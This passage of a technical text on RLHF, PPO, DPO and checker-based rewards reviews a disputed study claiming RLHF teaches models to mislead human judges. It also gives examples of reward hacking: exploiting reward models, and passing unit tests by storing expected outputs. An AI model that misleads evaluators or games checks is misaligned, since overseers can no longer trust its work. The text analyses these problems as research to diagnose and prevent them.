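The larger models are evidence that PPO does not have to be fragile. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate, 0.000003, for SFT, reward modelling and PPO at every size, without searching for a better one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, by contrast, recommends a learning rate 10 to 100 times smaller for PPO than for SFT. However, the team took most of their other settings from OpenAI's paper and code, so they benefited from searches OpenAI had already done.

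### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

A faulty setup can also lead researchers to the wrong conclusion about RLHF itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, claimed that standard RLHF makes models better at persuading people that wrong answers are right. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model was given a question about a long story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In a second task, a model of the same size wrote programs.

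People then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved more of the trained models' work, although correctness barely improved:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong work that people approved, before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
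| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted on LessWrong in December 2025, argue that bugs caused much of the original result. They reran the experiment with the general reward model, intending to build on it, and found the same pattern of rising reward and slightly falling accuracy. But about 98% of a trained policy's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The original team's published SFT model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

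The code cut each story to its first 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it couldn't check an answer against the text, but it could still reward an argument that sounded convincing.

These limits nearly guarantee one of the paper's findings. If a policy can work out 12% of the answers and has to guess between two options for the rest, its accuracy can't exceed about 56%, though partial clues might raise this a little. PPO therefore had almost no way to improve correctness, whatever the reward.

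Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, which required switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 because it accepts longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward.

They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but their control run contradicts this. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. Changing the model or the prompts must therefore have been enough to remove the original pattern. They didn't test these changes separately, partly because each run took about three days on eight A100 processors.

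The original team replied that it had deliberately limited the reward model's input because human judges often can't check a long source in the time they have. It added that many developers shorten inputs, and that it had not asked for deception through its prompts, examples or rewards. The critics say the paper doesn't mention these choices anywhere. That is slightly too strong, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so readers could hardly have learned the design from the table.

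Wen, Zhong and colleagues had also run PPO with a reward for actual correctness, and correctness improved. They took this as a sign that their implementation was sound. The result is good evidence that the PPO code could raise the reward it was given, but that run didn't use a reward model, so it doesn't test the reward models' inputs.

Both sides accept that optimising for human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, but they disagree about whether this experiment shows that happening under ordinary conditions. For question answering, the critics' case is strong enough that the reported numbers shouldn't count as typical of RLHF. The case against the programming result is weaker. The critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, but they didn't rerun that training. They also didn't repeat any of the human evaluations.

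### Finding the cause of a bad run

Reward rose in Huang and colleagues' failed runs as well as their successful ones, and it rose in the disputed experiment too, so a developer needs other measurements to locate a fault:

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Read the exact inputs after shortening | The model lacks text it needs | Data processing |
| Split reward-model accuracy by batch of comparisons | Some batches are near 50% | Comparisons or reward model |
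| Compare the reward model with an outside judge | They often disagree | Reward model |
| Track the outside judge's scores during PPO | They fall while reward rises | Over-optimisation |
| Train on a reward with known right answers | Reward doesn't rise | PPO code or settings |
| Compute KL before the first update and ratios on the first pass | KL isn't 0, or ratios aren't 1 | Code or numerical precision |
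| Repeat with other seeds | Only some runs fail | Unstable settings or a weak reward model |
| Count and read the answers | One letter dominates, or spaces vanish | Depends on the pattern |

The second check matters because average accuracy can hide large differences between batches. The smallest reward model in the Reddit reproduction was 77.1% accurate on one batch of comparisons and 50.8% accurate on another.

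No single row is enough to diagnose a problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a KL divergence above 15 nats as a sign that the learning rate is too high. That rule would have flagged both failed Reddit runs, but in the simulated experiments described earlier, some policies were still improving well beyond 15 nats. The guide also lists two possible causes for a reward that never rises, and they need quite different remedies. Either the learning rate is too low or the reward model provides too little signal.

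Some faults produce no error message. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes PPO runs in which the small set of added LoRA parameters stopped receiving gradients, so the program kept running without training them. It also reports probability ratios that overflowed in a 16-bit number format and policies that collapsed while being optimized for reward. After testing fifteen configurations, it advises using PPO on small models only if the SFT model's perplexity is below 20 (an average loss of about 3.0 per token).

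Large systems often generate answers with one copy of the policy and train another, which adds another source of error. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), small mismatches between the copies' weights or numerical precision can stall the reward or make training diverge, often only after a long and expensive run. The paper therefore proposes reproducing such failures on smaller models.

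Software libraries have made PPO much easier to run. Hugging Face's TRL library includes ready-made PPO and DPO trainers, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* configures in a few lines. A developer no longer has to write the advantage calculation or the limit on each update. But Wen, Zhong and colleagues also used a ready-made library, TRLX, and the disputed faults were in the length limits and in the text their code passed to the models. SFT can have the same kind of mistake, as their SFT model's preference for B suggests. However, an SFT developer has only one model's inputs to inspect, while in their RL stage the policy and the reward model were each missing different parts of the story.

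## Training on preferences without a separate reward model

A developer can avoid some of these faults by removing the part of the pipeline where they arise. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement-learning stage. SuperHF keeps the reward model but replaces PPO with supervised updates. For mathematics and code, a program that checks answers can replace the reward model, though reinforcement learning remains. All three methods save work or remove a source of error, but only the checker gives developers a test as direct as the one they have in SFT. It works only for tasks with checkable answers.

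### Deriving DPO

For any reward r, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got around the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

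r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Since Z(x) depends on the prompt but not on the answer, the last term is the same for both answers and cancels. This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the starting model:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)])

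The quantity β log(π/π₀) is called the implicit reward. It is zero for every answer when training begins, so the loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1, predicting a 73% preference for one answer requires its implicit reward to be one point higher than the other's. To reach that gap, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow about 22,000-fold from its starting value. If both answers are 100 tokens long, this requires raising the probability of each preferred token by only about 5% and lowering that of each rejected token by about 5%.

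Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how wrong the implicit reward is, so a pair misordered by three points gets a weight of 0.95, and a pair ordered correctly by three points gets 0.05. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### What DPO saves

DPO needs no separate reward model, value function or sampling during training, but it does need the starting model's probabilities for every answer in the dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the open models that Malik and colleagues later used, computed these once and stored them, so the starting model didn't have to stay in memory. By the earlier rule of thumb, DPO then needs about as much memory as SFT and less than half as much as PPO.

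In the team's comparison, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about fourteen times as much machine time. The team also found reward models hard to evaluate, so it did most of its preference training with DPO.

DPO moves some of the sampling to before training. The team found that DPO worked better when the comparisons included answers from the SFT model it starts from, so a developer who wants the best result has to generate and judge new answers first. The data then stay fixed, while the policy's answers change during training.

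### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate score for the policy to exploit, but the policy's answers can still get worse as training continues. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 of the Reddit summary comparisons. They trained for one epoch with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

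For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. When β was low, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after a quarter of the epoch, or about 23,000 comparisons, and then declined. The 1-billion-parameter policies moved farthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately.

The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fitted these win rates well, but so did the form they had used for best-of-N, a quadratic in the same distance, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the general shape of the curves is more trustworthy than the exact position of any peak.

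DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between two implicit rewards widens. IPO penalises any departure from a gap of one point, and it over-optimised less. SLiC's loss reaches zero at a gap of one point and doesn't push the gap wider, yet SLiC did about as badly as DPO. The incentive to keep widening gaps therefore can't be the only cause of over-optimisation.

DPO trains on a fixed dataset, as SFT does, but choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss may not give the best model. In summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a DPO policy's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ordering comparisons. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

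### Rare comparisons and repeated passes

The earlier three-option example also applies to DPO. If option 3 beats option 1 in their only comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as the policy moves probability from option 1 to option 3. This mistake changes the policy directly, whereas in RLHF it first produces a wrong score, which a developer might notice before starting PPO.

Repeating the data can therefore do harm. In early experiments with UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-judged comparisons, the *Tulu 3* team started from an SFT model with an average test score of 55.7. The team used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log ratio by the answer's length, to reduce the advantage of long answers. One epoch raised the score to 57.3, but three epochs with the same settings lowered it to 53.4. At a fifth of the learning rate, three epochs gave 56.1. These appear to be single runs, but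 they resemble the RewardBench 2 results, in which extra passes did the most harm at a high learning rate.

The team also tried to get more comparisons out of the same answers, since UltraFeedback's four answers per prompt can form six pairs. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 this way left the average score about the same and slightly worsened results on three tests, whereas adding new prompts helped. Pairs that shared answers had also caused trouble for InstructGPT's reward model, so the problem affects both methods.

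### Probability that moves to unseen answers

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives to the two answers, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although 14 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody compared. In SFT, the loss on an example falls only when that example becomes more probable.

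The probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers often both fall during training. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, then later got worse. Some probability may have to shift to answers outside the dataset, since the best answer to a prompt may not be in it.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes DPO riskier than PPO. They prove that any policy PPO can reach by exploiting a fully fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss. They also give an example in which DPO can do worse. In the only comparison, answer 1 is preferred to answer 2, and the starting model gives each of them a probability of 50% and answer 3 a probability of zero. A policy that writes answer 3 90% of the time and answer 1 the rest of the time minimises the DPO loss. PPO can't produce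 this policy, because the KL penalty for writing answer 3 would be infinite.

The example depends on that probability being exactly zero. Language models give every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so a reward model that overrates answer 3 could lead PPO to it as well. The theorem also covers every policy that minimises the loss, whether or not training is likely to find it.

The more practical difference is that PPO calculates its KL penalty on answers the policy has just generated, whereas DPO doesn't use them. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. The reward model also overrated some missing answers, but the penalty kept the policy trained with PPO from choosing them often.

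### What a developer can no longer do

A developer can still calculate the implicit reward and test its accuracy, but the results above suggest that this accuracy is weak evidence about the policy. The developer also loses the other uses of a separate reward model, such as choosing SFT checkpoints and running best-of-N sampling.

A reward model can score answers to prompts that have no comparisons, whereas DPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran PPO on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without using the correct answers. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. But mathematics prompts helped only when the reward model was strong enough. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, they gave worse results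 than ordinary UltraFeedback prompts.

### PPO against DPO

Ivison and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, training both on the same comparisons. PPO's average score was 0.1 to 1.2 points higher than DPO's with each of the five datasets. PPO did better at coding, safety and reasoning but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. DPO's average score ranged from 54.7 with one dataset, which was below the SFT model's score, to 61.0 with another.

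This table puts their results beside those from other Tulu models. Each row uses its own set of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Experiment | SFT model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues, average over five datasets | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 |
| Ivison and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 61.3 | 64.1 | 64.9 |
| *Tulu 3*, early model, UltraFeedback | 55.7 | 55.2 (57.3 with the length correction) | 55.5 |
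| Malik and colleagues, Tulu 3 8B | 54.1 | 60.3 | 60.7 |

The last row gives only weak support for PPO. PPO's score of 60.7 is the best of the nine matched runs described earlier, and its 0.4-point lead could easily come from picking the best run.

On Llama 3, a 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the PPO score from 64.9 to 65.8. When Ivison and colleagues then added mathematics and coding prompts, the PPO score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's, and the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6. One change to the setup can therefore eliminate a modest average advantage for PPO. Ivison and colleagues write in one sentence that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but PPO is ahead in two of the three runs in their table.

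Other papers disagree about which method is better, perhaps because of how much tuning each method received. The 2023 paper that introduced DPO reported that it did at least as well as PPO on summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues first improved PPO, for example with larger batches and a slowly updated reference model, and then found that it beat DPO in every experiment. The *Tulu 3* team trained its reward model only once, without tuning it, and PPO did slightly worse than DPO in the team's later, more careful comparison. On this evidence, a well-tuned PPO run can be a little better than DPO, but a developer without the resources to tune PPO has little reason to expect it to do better.

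### Keeping the reward model and dropping PPO

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the instability comes from PPO itself. The method samples several answers to each prompt, for example 16, and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It then fine-tunes the policy on that answer with the SFT loss and a KL penalty, and repeats with new samples. This needs no value function or advantage calculation, but it takes longer to run than PPO.

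They compared PPO and SuperHF over 100 training runs with different settings, starting from 7-billion-parameter models. The loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs and in none of the SuperHF runs. Reward rose in 15% of the PPO runs and 85% of the SuperHF runs. The low figure for PPO suggests that many of the settings were poor, since Huang and colleagues later got reliable results from larger models with a single learning rate. The comparison is still useful to a developer who doesn't know the right settings in advance.

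SuperHF doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Policies trained with it also exploited the reward model when the KL penalty was too weak, so a developer still has to check whether a higher reward means better answers.

### Rewards from a checker

A program can check some answers without learning from preferences. *Tulu 3* used this approach after DPO and called it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy gets 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for an incorrect one, and PPO maximises this score minus the usual KL penalty. The training set had about 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 instructions with a constraint that a program could test.

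These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | After DPO | After training with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Safety | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 |

The team chose the final checkpoint by its results on MATH and IFEval, so the gains on those two tests may be slightly overstated. The 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose by only 0.1 points.

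A checker isn't trained on preference comparisons, so it can't overfit them. If it compares numbers correctly, it does so however strange the rest of the answer looks, so it doesn't become less accurate as the policy changes. A developer can also run it on held-out problems, where a rising score means that the policy gets more of them right. RLHF lacks such a direct test. For these tasks, the test is also better than SFT's held-out loss, because it accepts a correct solution in any wording.

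The difficulties of reinforcement learning remain. The final 8-billion-parameter run took 65 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 10 hours for DPO, though the team chose a checkpoint from before the end of the run. A correct-or-incorrect reward also gives no signal when every sampled answer gets the same score. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, 16 attempts will all fail about 98% of the time.

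A learned reward model was still useful, since PPO worked best when the value function started as a copy of a general reward model. But adding that model's scores to the checker's reward gave worse results on GSM8K and made the average scores noisier. In most experiments, moving further from the starting model also lowered the average over all tests, even though the policy got better at the checked task.

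### What a checker misses

A checker measures only what it was programmed to test. A mathematics checker that compares final numbers gives full reward to a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number. A checker for the instruction "answer without the letter u" can confirm that the letter is absent, but not that the answer is useful. Land and Bikel's audit found errors of this kind in benchmark labels.

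Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, have similar gaps. Suppose the tests for a sorting program use only two lists. A program that stores the two sorted lists and prints the matching one will pass, even if it can't sort any other list. The programming reward in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' disputed experiment had this weakness because it used only the two easiest tests. Adding more tests narrows the gap, but the developer has to think of the cases the policy might exploit.

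Many tasks have no checker of this kind, because no program can determine whether advice is sensible or a condolence letter is kind. A rubric breaks such a judgement into smaller questions, which a language model answers. For a question about storing leftover rice, a developer might give three points for saying how quickly to cool it, two for saying how long it keeps and one for staying under 100 words. A 140-word answer that gives both facts would score 5 out of 6. A program can count the words, but a language model has to judge the other two items.

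The developer then has to evaluate the judge, as with a reward model. The judge might give points to an answer that says it will explain cooling times but never does, and reinforcement learning would make such answers more common. The judge might also score every item correctly while the policy adds false claims that the rubric doesn't cover. Scoring items separately makes these errors easier to find than a single overall score would, but the developer still needs people or a better judge to look for them.

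There is some evidence that judging several qualities separately helps. Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback reached 61.0 when the labels came from the average of separate ratings, and 60.3 when they came from one overall rating. In *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o likewise rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. In a test of five language-model judges, the resulting DPO policies scored between 56.6 and 57.3, so the choice of judge made little difference, though the judges could share the same mistakes. Both studies used these ratings to label a fixed dataset, so the policy couldn't adapt its answers to the judge during training.

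### Methods in current use

Developers often use several of these methods in sequence, as the Tulu 3 team did with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with a checker. Checkers haven't replaced reward models, which developers still trained in 2025 and 2026 for Command A, Nemotron-Cascade and *R-Align*. GRPO, now widely used instead of PPO, still needs rewards from a checker or a reward model.
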